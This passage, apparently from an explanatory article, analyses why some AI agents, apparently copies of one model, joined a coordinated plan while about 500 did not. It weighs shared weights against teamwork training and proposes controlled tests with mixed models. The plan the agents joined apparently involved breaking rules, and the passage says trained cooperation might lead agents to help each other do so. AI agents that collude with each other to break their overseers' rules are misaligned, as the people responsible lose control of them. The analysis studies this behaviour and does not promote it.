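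About 500 agents did not join. If they had the same weights as the others, those weights weren't enough to make every copy take part. The 500 may still have had the same goals as the rest, since some may have finished early, never seen the relevant messages or had other work to do. Any that refused on principle would be more interesting, but the total doesn't show whether any did.

To isolate the role of the weights, someone would have to repeat the test in a secure setting with a mixed group of models. If agents joined plans from copies more readily than equally good plans from other models, that would support the weak claim. If they joined both kinds of plan equally often, a shared task and a place to talk would be enough to explain what happened.

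### Does training for teamwork spread?

A post on an online forum in September 2026 suggested another possible cause. When developers train several agents to cooperate on tasks, the agents may learn a general tendency to cooperate, which then appears in situations the developers never intended. This tendency might lead agents to help each other break the rules.

This is plausible but unproven. OpenAI Five's ability to play alongside human teammates is a modest precedent. But it also played against identical copies on the other team, so training for teamwork didn't make it cooperate with everyone.

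The hypothesis makes different predictions from an explanation based on identical weights. If it is right, models trained to work in teams should cooperate more than otherwise similar models trained alone, even with partners that have different weights. Models trained to compete, as in SPIRAL, might cooperate less. The SPIRAL experiments measured whether competitive training improved reasoning and play in other games, but not whether it changed how the models behaved toward a copy when both could gain.
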